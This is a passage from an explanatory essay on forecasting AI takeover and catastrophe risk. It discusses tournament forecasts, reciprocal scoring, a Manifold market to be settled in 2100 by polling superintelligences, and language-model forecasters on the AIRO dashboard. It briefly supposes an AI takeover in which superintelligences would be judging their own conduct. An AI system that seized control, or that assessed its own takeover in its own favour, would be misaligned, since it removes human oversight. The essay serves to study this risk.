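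These errors may be one mistake repeated, since a person who underestimates AI in general will underestimate it on every test. Some experts therefore see no special problem and expect later forecasts to be closer. Others suspect that the method that usually works best, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly, is a poor fit for AI. The record gives forecasters reason to move their AGI dates earlier, but it contains almost no evidence about whether AGI, once built, would take over.

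More results will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Paying people to predict one another

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which grades long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two independent groups and paying each person more the closer they come to the other group's median. If the other group is competent and trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to try equally hard. The organiser can pay within weeks, so nobody gains by answering zero on the assumption that a takeover would prevent grading.

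Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to win the prize.

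That solution assumes that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same number. This may be roughly true for pandemics, but careful people have reached very different probabilities for takeover. A person who believes 20% but expects the other group to say 1% earns the most by predicting 1%. The 2022 tournament also collected people's own probabilities but could not reward their accuracy.

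Karger and colleagues tested the method in two experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned people to different scoring systems for questions whose answers could be checked. People scored on predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people scored on the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. In the second, superforecasters ranked 13 American policies by their effect on Covid-19 deaths, and the researchers thought the ranking held up well afterwards. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and neither experiment involved an unprecedented event decades away.

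Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other group lacks. The proposed remedy is large teams. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with information that AI companies keep secret, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2022 medians are now public, so future participants can simply adjust those numbers slightly. Their answers might then converge without anyone having learned anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for this subject but allow that the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years. The method is a good way to make people work hard on a forecast, which may improve accuracy for questions about the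 next few years, but for 2100 it mainly measures what careful forecasters think other careful forecasters believe.

### Asking the survivors

Isaac King runs a market on Manifold about the correct probability, as of 2023, that smarter-than-human AI would cause human extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. He plans to settle it in 2100 by polling human experts and superintelligences.

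Scoring forecasts against experts' later estimates of the risk could reward a high forecast even if no takeover happened. Historians consider the Cuban Missile Crisis dangerous even though it ended without a nuclear war, and experts in 2100 might likewise decide from the near misses of the 2030s that the risk had been 20%. They would know far more than anyone does now about how AI systems developed their goals.

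The poll can take place only if humanity is still around. One trader suggested that if AGI always led to catastrophe, the poll would happen only in a world where nobody had built it, and people there might wrongly conclude that the danger had been small. Another expected enormous hindsight bias. King's wording also leaves out a takeover under which people live comfortably, and in that case the superintelligences in the poll would be judging their own conduct. The market's price is best read as today's traders' guess about what people will think 74 years from now, and it has all the problems of a distant payout.

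### AI forecasters and smaller losses

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, on 11 September. On this public dashboard, several leading language models forecast catastrophic events, and the institute can track their estimates in near real time. According to Harford, the events range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. He reports that the models put the chance of AI causing that highest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050.

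The institute's human experts gave 0.3% and 2% for an AI catastrophe by the same two dates. The rough agreement is weak confirmation, for the same reason it was when language models matched AI researchers' 10%. Both sets of forecasts are also about deaths, not takeovers.

The models have forecasting skill. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

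Takeover is a different kind of question from those in the tournament. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters underestimate AI progress, as humans do. About a year ago they were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen if AGI arrived by 2030. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't fix this, because the model just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether models can predict the effect of a single decision, since researchers can reload a saved game and change only that decision. Nobody has shown that the models can forecast decades ahead. Researchers could test this by removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and having it forecast a period whose outcome is already known.

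AIRO's lower rungs are its most trustworthy part. If the models give each of fifty different billion-pound losses a 20% chance and about ten happen, that will be good reason to trust the models' estimates for losses of that size. The top rung has the same weakness as a market ladder of death tolls, because disasters that stay small can't show how often one would grow to kill hundreds of millions.
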